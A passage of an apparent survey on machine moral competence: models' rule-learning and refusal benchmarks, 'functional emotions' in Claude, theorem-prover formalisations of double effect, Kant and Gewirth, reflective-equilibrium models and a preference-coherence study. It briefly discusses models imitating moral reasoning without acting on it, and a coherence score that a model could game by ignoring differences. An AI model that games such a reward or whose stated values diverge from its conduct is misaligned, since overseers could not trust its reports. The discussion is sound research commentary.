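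Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group harmless quirks that nobody enforced. The models that were best at following the real rule also copied the most quirks, and they often included them when describing the rule. The researchers next limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that took up many of those words, such as starting an answer with a sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying, used up their words and did worse at following the rule and answering the questions.

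The two experiments may not conflict. In *NormGym*, a red cross appears immediately after the offending act, so there is little doubt about its cause. In the other experiment, the feedback is silence after a long message, which could be a response to anything in the message. The experiments also used different models. Together, the results suggest that a strong model can tell a rule from a habit when feedback is clear, but they don't justify assuming that it will when feedback is vague, as it often is among people.

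These rules are conventions, like not talking in class, so a model's success at learning them is little evidence of whether it understands why hurting someone is wrong. A model could do badly in *NormGym* and still be good at moral reasoning, or do perfectly and be dangerous, because an agent that quickly learned whatever a community enforced would also learn cruel rules in a place like the court of JoJo's father. A morally competent agent needs to be able to learn local rules and also to recognise when a rule is bad, as the models in *Blind Refusal* often did.

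### Knowing what to do and doing it

Most of these tests only require a model to write something, so they reveal little about practical competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry that Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. A model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments, in which case its good advice would be weak evidence of how it would act.

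The studies that come closest to testing conduct report different results. Many models in *Blind Refusal* gave the reasons against a rule and then declined to act on them. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed a rule that it knew. But a stated rule in a simple game is easy to follow, since obeying it only makes the route slightly longer. People find it harder to do what they know is right when someone in authority tells them to do otherwise. A closer test would let a model control the pump, tell it to follow the ward's rule, and check whether it stopped the dose when the patient's breathing slowed.

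Lazar suspects that nothing fundamental prevents models from moving from analytical to practical competence. He thinks this will require a model's judgements to cohere with one another and with what the model does. *Incoherent Values?*, a paper from his group, begins to measure the first kind of coherence. He may be right, but research has not yet established this. His group ran or helped to run most of the favourable studies, and other researchers have yet to confirm some of them.

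### What this means for sentimentalism

A model that had moral knowledge but no affect would refute the claim that moral knowledge requires affect. The tests give reasonable evidence that models have such knowledge. A model that can list 89% of the considerations a philosopher would raise, and explain them in cases it has never seen, appears to have a good deal of moral knowledge, even if it sometimes applies it badly.

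A sentimentalist can reply that the models got this knowledge from text written by people who had felt pity, guilt and outrage. On this view, moral knowledge needs affect somewhere in its history, but not in everyone who has it. The reply is sensible, but it gives up the original claim, because it allows an unfeeling machine to know that another dose would be wrong, and why, as long as feeling creatures had worked it out first. To keep even the weaker claim, the sentimentalist would have to show that models fail when a moral problem is new and human writing offers no guidance. Tests based on familiar kinds of dilemma can't settle whether they do.

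It is also uncertain whether the models lack affect. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) discusses work by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the numbers inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found 171 patterns that correspond to emotion concepts such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. These patterns vary with how positive or negative the conversation is and influence what the model writes. The researchers call them "functional emotions" but do not claim that Claude feels anything.

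A pattern that represents desperation in a language model need not be a form of desperation. A model trained to predict text has to track whether a character is desperate, because this affects what the character will say next, and a novelist can do the same while feeling calm. The pattern's influence on the model's output strengthens the comparison with emotion, but *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* argues that this influence is too limited. In people and other animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the patterns in Claude change the output without doing all this. The patterns are also more uniform than human emotions, which appear differently in the brain on different occasions.

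Even if the patterns worked exactly like emotions, sentimentalism would gain support only if the model's moral judgements depended on them. Researchers could test this with a version of Koenigs's study of patients with prefrontal damage, suppressing any patterns for guilt or distress in the model and giving it the same dilemmas. If it then approved of smothering a baby to save several people more often than before, but still condemned abandoning a baby for convenience, emotion-like processes would seem to affect its judgements much as emotions appear to affect people's. If its judgements didn't change, the model would be a better candidate for a moral judge without affect.

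Neither result would settle the constitutive claim, because benchmarks cannot support or refute a definition of moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it, however good their answers are.

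## The doctrine of double effect in a theorem prover

A language model explains its verdicts in ordinary prose, where a gap in the reasoning is easy to miss. A *theorem prover* is a program that uses fixed rules to try to derive a conclusion from statements in a formal logic, so a person or another program can check every step. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines that apply some ethical theory. They note that some researchers build such machines partly to understand the theory better.

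Researchers have programmed the *doctrine of double effect*, a principle that can permit a harm as a side effect but not as a means. For example, a doctor may be acting permissibly if she gives a dying patient a large dose of an opioid to relieve his pain, knowing that it may shorten his life. She is not acting permissibly if she gives the same dose to end his pain by killing him.

### Writing the doctrine in symbols

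In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine in a form that a theorem prover can apply. They considered Mikhail's version too imprecise to automate.

Their language describes the world with *fluents*, facts that can start or stop being true. The fluent dead(P) means that person P is dead, and Holds(dead(P), 5) means that P is dead at time 5. It also has operators for states of mind. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and the operators B and I express belief and intention in the same way. O(a, t, σ, φ) means that agent a ought to make φ true in situation σ.

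States of mind need special operators because ordinary logic treats two names for the same thing as interchangeable. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of a certain knife, but doesn't know that the owner is Moe. If "knows" were an ordinary relation, the prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that she knows the killer is Moe. Intention raises the same problem, since Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but did not intend to marry his mother.

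In the table, Γ is everything in the program's input, α is the action, and γ is the margin by which good must outweigh harm. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ follows from the input, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it does not. A good effect g can be the absence of something bad, such as a death.

| Condition | In symbols (slightly simplified) |
|---|---|
| F1: no duty forbids the action | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
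| F2: the good outweighs the harm by more than γ | Γ ⊢ Σ(value of the fluents α starts − value of those it ends) > γ |
| F3a: the agent intends some good effect | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some g |
| F3b: the agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad effect b |
| F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬(Holds(b, t₁) ▷ Holds(g, t₂)) for every b and g |

The symbol ▷ means "is a means to". To test for this, the program removes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm. If the good effect then fails to happen, the harm counts as a means. Otherwise it counts as a side effect.

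Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also give a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act. They left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. Someone who thinks affect is part of moral competence might regret this omission most, although an agent could have such a preference without feeling anything.

The table follows their explanations in words rather than their formulas, because two of the formulas in the version they posted in March 2017 seem to be reversed. The formula for F1 has an extra "not", so a forbidden action would pass and one known to be permissible would fail. The formula for ▷ removes the statements that do not mention the victim and keeps the rest. These are probably slips in the text, since the program gave the expected answers. But both formulas are grammatical, so a prover would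 have accepted them.

### What the prover returns

Their two trolley cases are the switch and push cases, except that the action saves two people instead of five and kills one. Each death has a value of −1, so the action has a net gain of 1, which is above the margin of 0.5. The input for each case is just under 40 formulas, and each check took the prover less than a second.

Switching passes F1 to F4, but pushing fails only F4. If the program removes the third person from the switching case, the trolley still changes track and the two survive, so his death is a side effect. If it removes him from the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley and the two die, so his death is a means of saving them.

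Most people give the same verdicts, which is some support for the same-verdicts claim. But the people who wrote the input already knew the usual answers. The input included a duty to save the two people, and the program derived the agent's intention to save them from his belief in that duty. Nothing in the input implied an intention to kill, so even pushing passed F3b, as would a murder if the input left out the murderer's intention.

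The test for means also gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a hospital sends a doctor to treat two patients with a dangerous infection. She catches it, and they recover. Her infection is a side effect, but because the patients would have died without her, the program would count it as a means of saving them and reject the decision to send her. The test checks whether the good effect depends on the victim, rather than on the harm to her. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is far from perfect.

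The doctrine itself also conflicts with some intuitions. In one case, the side track loops back to the main one, and the diverted trolley stops only because it hits someone on the loop. Many people accept the diversion, although the harm is a means of stopping the trolley. Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect* permits some acts of this kind, provided the agent does not intend the harm.

Applying the doctrine to a real machine requires knowing what the machine intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Someone who saw only this action couldn't tell which car complied. Asking the car would help only if it answered honestly, and the same problem arises with the con man and with language models.

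### Chisholm's puzzle

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's "ought" takes a situation as well as an action because simpler versions lead to contradictions. In standard *deontic logic*, the formal logic of obligation, Op means that p ought to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* compares obligation with necessity. Just as p is possible if not-p is not necessary, p is permissible if not-p is not obligatory. The analogy is imperfect because whatever is necessary is true, but people do not always do what they ought to do. Standard deontic logic requires only that obligations be consistent, so p and not-p cannot both be obligatory. A common reading of Op is that p is true in every ideal world.

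In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that this logic cannot handle. It consists of four ordinary statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four could easily be true, and none follows from the others. Let g mean that Jones goes and t that he tells them. The most literal translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two formulas imply Ot, because in every ideal world Jones goes, and whenever he goes he tells them. But the last two imply O¬t. Jones therefore ought to tell them and ought not to, which the logic rules out. In most logics anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could then derive that Jones ought to do anything at all.

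Translating the second or third statement differently removes the contradiction but makes a statement redundant.

| Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | 2 follows from 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

The redundancy arises because, in this logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Since Jones does not go, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is automatically true, but so is "if he goes, he ought to sing". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, many similar systems have the same problem.

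A *dyadic* deontic logic avoids it by writing O(t | g) for "given g, t ought to be the case". One interpretation of this is that t is true in the best of the situations where g is true. Suppose it would be best for Jones to tell his neighbours he is coming and then go, second best to say nothing and stay at home, and worst to tell them he is coming and then stay at home. Then he ought to tell them given that he goes, and ought not to given that he stays, and these two obligations don't contradict each other. *Isabelle*, a program for writing and checking proofs, can work with either kind of logic. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) describes running the same small example under both by changing only which definition of "ought" the program loads.

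Some duties apply only after someone has broken another duty, and these matter on a hospital ward. A nurse ought not to give an overdose, but if she has given one, she ought to give the antidote. A machine using the simpler logic could fail just when something has already gone wrong.

When a formal system conflicts with an intuition, either could be wrong. Someone who accepts double effect might decide, after thinking about the looped track, that his first reaction was wrong. But logicians responded to Chisholm's puzzle by changing the logic rather than deciding that Jones's duties are impossible.

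### A machine-checked proof that every agent has rights

Other researchers have formalised whole moral theories. The philosopher Alan Gewirth's *principle of generic consistency* holds that every agent, just by acting for a purpose, must accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. In his argument, someone who acts for a purpose regards it as good. She needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so she must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. The same reasoning applies to every other agent, so she must accept that they have this right too.

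Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote this argument in Isabelle using a dyadic deontic logic. In 2019 they added a proof of a stronger version, that from each agent's standpoint every agent has the right. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. The program Nitpick also found a tiny imaginary world in which all the premises are true, so they do not contradict one another.

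Gewirth's stated premises were not enough to complete the proof, though, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add others, which are marked by comments in the Isabelle file, *Theory GewirthArgument*. The most important addition is roughly that if something is possible and by its nature good for an agent, it ought to be the case. They looked for the weakest premise that would work, and do not claim to defend Gewirth's theory.

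Much of the controversy is about this added premise. JoJo, the dictator's son, could agree that freedom is good for him and that his victims' freedom is good for them, but still deny that anyone ought to respect another person's freedom. Gewirth wanted to show that JoJo would then be contradicting himself, but the proof shows this only if JoJo accepts the added premise, which he has good reason to reject.

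The definition of interference is also odd, though Isabelle accepts it like any other premise. In the formal version, someone interferes with an agent's well-being if and only if that well-being is no longer possible. So if an incurable disease makes a patient's well-being impossible, some individual must be interfering with it.

### Kant in Isabelle

One version of Immanuel Kant's supreme moral principle, the *categorical imperative*, requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) formalized this version in a dyadic deontic logic in Isabelle, using about 100 lines of code. She showed that it does not follow from the logic alone, added it as an axiom, and checked that the result was consistent.

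Her program evaluates *maxims*, which combine a circumstance, an act and a goal, such as "when short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy cash". It follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, under which a maxim is wrong if it would no longer achieve its goal when everyone acted on it. If everyone made such promises, nobody would lend. The program assumes that a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, and that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells. It proves from these assumptions that lying is wrong. It also proves that joking is permissible, since a joke can amuse people who do not believe it.

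Singh also used the program on a famous objection to Kant, whose principle seems to forbid lying to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard replies that a murderer normally hides his plans and thinks you do not know them, so he would believe the lie even if everyone lied to murderers. The program proves that the lie is permissible, as Korsgaard concludes, but without her reasoning. According to a comment beside the proof, it does not use the common-sense assumptions taken from her, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

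By writing the theory out, Singh learned that her axiom produced a contradiction when a maxim's circumstance already included the act or goal, as in "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". She therefore excluded such maxims, which could not guide anyone's action anyway. Her version passed all eight of her tests of faithfulness to Kantian ethics, while an earlier formalisation passed two. She used the tests to guide her work, however, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

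The program can test only the maxim it receives. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes, because people with other names can still be trusted. Singh accepts that someone has to decide which circumstances are morally relevant. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) similarly notes that his logic condemns murdering a rival for a job, but might permit the same act under the true description "destroys a collection of cells".

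Olson wrote his proofs by hand. One is meant to show that a woman called Karli must sometimes help others, but in his notation the formula means that she is obliged to help someone *in order to have leisure time*. His logic also includes the rule that anyone who wills something wills whatever it entails. If the two people on the track can survive only when the trolley changes track, and that will kill the third, then anyone who wills their survival also wills his death. This rule removes the distinction between intended and foreseen harm on which double effect depends. Both programs could check their proofs perfectly and still reach different conclusions about what an agent intends.

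### What a proof certifies

A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises under the rules of the logic, but not that the premises are true or that words such as "harm" and "intends" fit the case. Suppose the premises are that the nurse ought to follow every ward rule and that a ward rule requires her to give the dose. A prover would certify the conclusion that she ought to give it, because the argument is valid, even though the first premise is false.

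Lazar counts translating the categorical imperative into programming languages among the "obviously ludicrous things" people once proposed. His footnote cites work on a different version of Kant's principle from Singh's. He thinks earlier systems lacked the morally informed perception that even basic moral skill requires. Singh concedes much of this, since she calls turning real situations into maxims an open problem.

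She defends the method because people can inspect a proof, and Isabelle can list the facts that each proof used. She contrasts this with Delphi, a program trained on human moral judgements. An early version of Delphi approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could trace that answer to a false premise because no explicit theory lay behind it. Inspection is a real advantage, since readers can find the odd definition of interference and the unused assumptions about the murderer only because Fuenmayor, Benzmüller and Singh had to write everything down. But it helps only with checking an argument, not with making a machine notice slow breathing.

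Language models can often pick out the relevant facts in a written case, which the provers can't do, so a model could translate the case into formulas and leave the deduction to a prover. The prover would catch invalid steps, but not a formula that was grammatical but wrong, like the one with the extra "not". If a model translated each premise correctly 95% of the time (an invented figure), and its errors were independent, all ten premises of a ten-premise argument would be correct only about 60% of the time.

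As a partial check, two models could translate the same argument separately, and the prover could test whether their formulas are equivalent. A difference would show that at least one translation was wrong or that the original was ambiguous. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If both models left out the patient's breathing, the prover could find their formulas equivalent and certify that the nurse ought to give the fatal dose.

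## Testing a set of moral intuitions for consistency

Moral judgements that each seem right can still contradict one another. In a well-known example, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared imaginary worlds that differ only in how many people live in them and how well their lives go. The table gives a small version with invented welfare numbers, where any number above 0 represents a life worth living.

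| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
| B | 20 at 70 | 1,400 | 70 |

Many people judge that A+ is not worse than A, because the ten extra people have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything. Parfit called this change *mere addition*. Many also judge that B is better than A+. *Overpopulation and the quality of life* (Parfit, 2004) describes changes like this, which seem to be improvements because the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose. Here the worse-off gain 50 each and the better-off lose 30. But many of the same people think that A is better than B, since everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

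These judgements conflict if "better than" is *transitive*, meaning that whenever x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+. That contradicts the judgement that A+ is not worse than A.

### Four ways out

Giving up any one of the four claims removes the contradiction.

| Claim given up | Ranking that fits the other three, best first |
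|---|---|
| A+ is not worse than A | A, B, A+ |
| B is better than A+ | A+, A, B |
| A is better than B | B, A+, A |
| "Better than" is transitive | None, because the judgements go round in a circle |

Logic therefore shows that at least one claim must go, but not which one. Philosophers have explored all four options.

People who rank worlds by average welfare reject the first claim, since the average falls from 100 to 60 in A+. But adding to A a single person at −10, whose life is worse than no life at all, would reduce the average only to 90. Their view therefore has the unpleasant consequence that adding this person would be better than adding ten people whose lives are worth living.

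Parfit suggested that A+ might be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good. Someone who accepts this can deny that B is better than A, but must also stop saying that A is better than B. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, rules out this response by changing the example so that the original people gain slightly when the extra people are added. If their welfare rises to 101, everyone in A+ has reason to be glad that the world is not like A, so A+ seems definitely better than A. If B is still better than A+, then B is better than A.

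Few philosophers reject the second claim. B has more total welfare, a higher average and more equality than A+, so anyone who prefers A+ has to explain why B is worse. They could answer that nobody in B has one of the best lives, but it is hard to see why that should matter more than the gains to the ten people who were at 20.

Huemer rejects the third claim and accepts that B is better than A, as do Torbjörn Tännsjö and some others. But the argument can be repeated. If each step doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by 30%, as the step from A to B does, 12 steps lead to a world of 40,960 people with welfare of about 1.4. Parfit called the general result the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any world full of happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

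Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have denied transitivity, though both admit it is very intuitive. The usual objection is that someone with circular preferences could lose money for nothing. If she prefers A+ to A, B to A+ and A to B, she might pay a little to swap A for A+, a little more to swap A+ for B, and more again to get back to A. Rachels and others reply that it may not always be rational to choose the better option, but Huemer complains that they give no independent reason for thinking so.

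The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* says it has been surprisingly hard to avoid that conclusion without accepting others that are just as counterintuitive. One response it lists is to accept that no satisfactory theory of population ethics exists.

Huemer thinks people can do better than giving up whichever claim they like least. He lists five signs that an intuition needs revising: it conflicts with other firm, widely shared intuitions; a known bias could explain it; several independent arguments count against it; it has little support from other intuitions or from theory; and there is a natural explanation of why the opposite would be true. He argues that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion shows all five. For example, people may prefer world A because they imagine living in it, and they may fail to grasp how many people the larger world contains.

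The second of these biases cannot explain why people prefer A to B in the small example, because anyone can imagine 20 people. The first sign, conflict with the other claims, also does not by itself show which claim to reject, because each of the four conflicts with the other three.

### Reflective equilibrium

The most popular method for resolving such conflicts is *reflective equilibrium*. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to Nelson Goodman, who used it to explain how people can justify rules of logic. John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. Someone using the method starts with her judgements and looks for principles that would explain them. When the two conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible. She has reached equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree.

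The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls wanted to start from *considered judgements*, which people make when they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. He also excluded judgements that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that this could discard useful judgements. For example, someone with far-right views might be only faintly drawn to equality, and that may be the judgement most worth developing.

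In a *narrow* equilibrium, people make only small changes to their starting judgements to fit some set of principles. In a *wide* equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle and argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could. To settle the question about A and B this way, a person would have to examine cases well beyond those three worlds, and evidence about biases of the kind Huemer describes.

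### Giving equilibrium a score

Critics have complained that the method is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer with a model that a computer can run. An agent has a set of *commitments*, which are the statements she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles. The program chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The score combines three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

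account = 1 − (p/n)²

systematicity = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)²

faithfulness = 1 − (d/n)²

Here n is the number of statements at issue, counting a statement and its denial as one. The penalty p is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each statement that the theory implies but the agent has not accepted. The theory has k principles and implies m statements, including the principles themselves. Finally, d is the number of starting commitments that the agent has given up. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set

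score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness.

Suppose a student starts with the three judgements about A, A+ and B and takes transitivity for granted. She also considers two principles, that the world with the larger total is better and that the world with the larger average is better, so she has five statements to test. The total principle implies her judgements that A+ is not worse than A and that B is better than A+, but contradicts her judgement that A is better than B. The average principle implies her judgements that B is better than A+ and that A is better than B, but contradicts her judgement that A+ is not worse than A.

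If she tries the total principle, p is 1.6, made up of 1 for the contradiction and 0.3 for each of two statements she has not yet accepted (the principle itself and the denial of its rival). Account is 1 − (1.6/5)², or about 0.90, and her score is about 0.964. The average principle gives the same score, and no other theory gives a higher one. Suppose the program breaks the tie at random and picks the total principle. In the next step she accepts everything it implies and gives up the judgement that A is better than B. Account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96, and the score reaches 0.996, where it stays. If the program had picked the average principle, she would have given up the judgement about A+ instead and ended with the same score.

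She might break the tie with a fourth judgement, that adding ten people at 20 to A is better than adding one person at −10. Of the two principles, only the total principle implies this. But she might then judge that the world of 40,960 people is worse than A, which only the average principle implies.

| Starting judgements | Final score, total principle | Final score, average principle |
|---|---|---|
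| The three about A, A+ and B | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Those and the one about the miserable person | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Those and the one about the 40,960 people | 0.992 | 0.992 |

The method gives a clear answer in the second row only because the student has not yet considered the larger world. A precise score can still rest on a poor choice of cases, which is one reason to want a wide equilibrium. The result also depends on the weights. If she gave faithfulness more weight than account, keeping all three original judgements would score best, even though they contradict each other. The model also treats her commitments as equally firm, although a real person might be far surer of one than of another.

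Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on seven statements with two rival principles. In one example, the starting commitments contradicted each other, and the process resolved this by dropping the one that fitted least well with the rest. They then ran the process from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95% of runs, it ended at the highest score available, and in three quarters of those the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% of runs ended at the highest score. The other runs stopped at a lower score because the program changes only the theory or only the commitments at each step, so it can miss an improvement that requires changing both.

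They also proved that the process always stops, because the score never falls and there are finitely many states. An equilibrium of this kind is therefore computable, but finding one may not be tractable. An agent can accept, reject or take no view on each statement, which gives 2,187 possible sets of commitments for seven statements and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for 40. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that a simpler version could change one commitment at a time, as people tend to do.

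Later work makes the early results look less general. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran four versions of the model under many more conditions. They could draw no general conclusion about how well any version performs, because the results depended so much on the weights and the number of statements. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used their own model to simulate communities. Every agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the communities rarely settled on just a few shared ones.

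### The problem of coherent prejudice

Suppose JoJo, the dictator's son, accepts the principle that whatever pleases the ruler is right, and his moral commitments are exactly those that follow from it. His theory has only one principle and he has no reason to revise any of his commitments, so he scores a perfect 1, slightly higher than the student who worried about A and B.

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had shown why a person's confidence in a moral belief should make it credible. A set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still be fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath add that Rawls's conditions on considered judgements would allow even the judgement that people are morally required to kill at random, because someone could make it calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain.

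One reply is that starting judgements have some credibility of their own. Catherine Elgin argues that people should presume in favour of them until they find a reason to give them up. This helps with the objection that coherent judgements could be fiction, because a person can no longer reach equilibrium just by inventing a consistent story. But JoJo remains a problem, because his starting judgements would get the same presumption as everyone else's.

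T. M. Scanlon puts more weight on the process. He thinks that a person who has carefully reached equilibrium may still be unjustified, and that others can look for where they think the person went wrong. JoJo, for example, may never have seriously considered the arguments against cruelty. If he did consider them and was unmoved, others could still reject his conclusions on Scanlon's view, but they would be relying on their own judgements.

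A better safeguard is evidence of reliability that does not come from the judgements being tested. We can detect some unreliable judgements because they change with something that the person making them thinks is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A judgement that depends on the order of the cases deserves less weight, even if it fits well with other judgements.

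Evidence can also undermine the factual beliefs behind many prejudices, such as the belief that some group of people feels less pain. Norman Daniels requires the background theories in a wide equilibrium to have some support apart from the judgements they are meant to back up. If JoJo says his family is naturally superior, and his only evidence is that it seems right for them to do as they please, the theory adds nothing to his case.

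Greene and Railton would both look at how JoJo learned his intuitions, but anyone who calls his upbringing a bad moral education already thinks that cruelty is wrong. If JoJo has no false factual beliefs and gives the same answers however the questions are worded, no one can use logic or psychology to show him that he is mistaken. Other people can reject his views only by relying on at least one moral judgement that he does not share.

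### Consistency in language models

Lazar distinguishes three properties that researchers might look for in a model's judgements. *Consistency*, in his narrow sense, means giving the same answer to the same question. *Robustness* means not changing the answer when something irrelevant changes. *Coherence* means that answers to relevantly different questions make sense together. Lazar bases coherence on reflective equilibrium, so he thinks a model can revise its earlier judgements but should treat an apparent contradiction as something to resolve. He cares about coherence mainly because an AI agent will face situations unlike any in its training. If its judgements do not fit together, its good behaviour in familiar cases is weak evidence of how it will behave in new ones.

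Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models have more coherent ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, suspected that this finding overstated the models' coherence, because it is fairly easy to find a pattern in a fixed set of choices. They tested whether the pattern held when they made one option better or worse.

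They took statements from Mazeika's study and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder of seven versions, ordered from worst to best with the original in the middle. They kept the 100 ladders whose order another model clearly confirmed. They then paired every version with each of 30 fixed statements about other things and asked the model 20 times per pair which of the two states of the world it preferred, switching the order of the options halfway through.

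The reasoning is the same as in Parfit's example. Suppose a model prefers the fifth rung to the fourth, and the fourth to some other statement. If it also prefers that statement to the fifth rung, its preferences are circular.

Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a row of seven percentages, showing how often the model chose each rung. The row passes if the percentages never fall from one rung to the next. A row of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fails because it drops from 50% to 48%. The main score is the share of a model's 3,000 rows that pass, so a higher score means greater coherence.

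Across 16 model set-ups, an average of 59.5% of rows passed. In the rest, preferences fell at least once. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but their choices were not always consistent with that ordering when they compared the rungs with something else. The table gives some of the scores with and without reasoning, which means working through the question in writing before answering.

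| Model | Rows that passed, without reasoning | Rows that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 that had been trained only to predict text.

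The test is strict because one small drop fails a row. Seven different percentages in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even the weakest model was far from choosing at random. On other measures, too, preferences mostly rose with the ladder. Ajayi and colleagues give no human scores for comparison, and people might fail many of the same rows.

In another respect, the test is too easy, because a row passes even if the percentages never change. A model that chose the comparison statement at every rung would score 100%. Sometimes that would be reasonable, for example if the comparison statement was about saving thousands of lives and the ladder was about someone's savings. But Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had unusually flat results, so some of its success may come from ignoring differences between rungs rather than weighing them consistently.

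Ajayi and colleagues found that models scored lower on personal freedom and religion than on life and species, and suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. This explanation is little more than a guess, because only three ladders concern personal freedom and only one concerns religion. Nearly half of the ladders concern American politics or personal finances, so the experiment measures preferences in general more than moral intuitions.

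A model with a high score could also have bad values. If it preferred more suffering to less in every comparison, it could be perfectly coherent, as JoJo is. Ajayi and colleagues accept this, and say that people can trust an agent only if its values are also reasonable. They hope to use their method to reward models for coherence during training. If developers rewarded only the share of rows that passed, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the rungs, so developers would also need to reward it for responding to differences that matter.

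## AI agents that combine formal rules with learned moral judgement

A theorem prover can check an argument about the slow-breathing patient but can't identify the breathing as important. A language model often can, but its judgements aren't always consistent with each other. An obvious response is to build a hybrid agent that combines explicit formal rules or rewards with learned moral judgement. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi argue for this in their manifesto *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023, revised 2025). They place existing methods on a range. At one end, designers write rules and impose them on a machine. At the other, the machine learns values from data without anyone stating a principle, as when developers train a language model on people's rankings of its answers.

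### The case for mixing rules and learning

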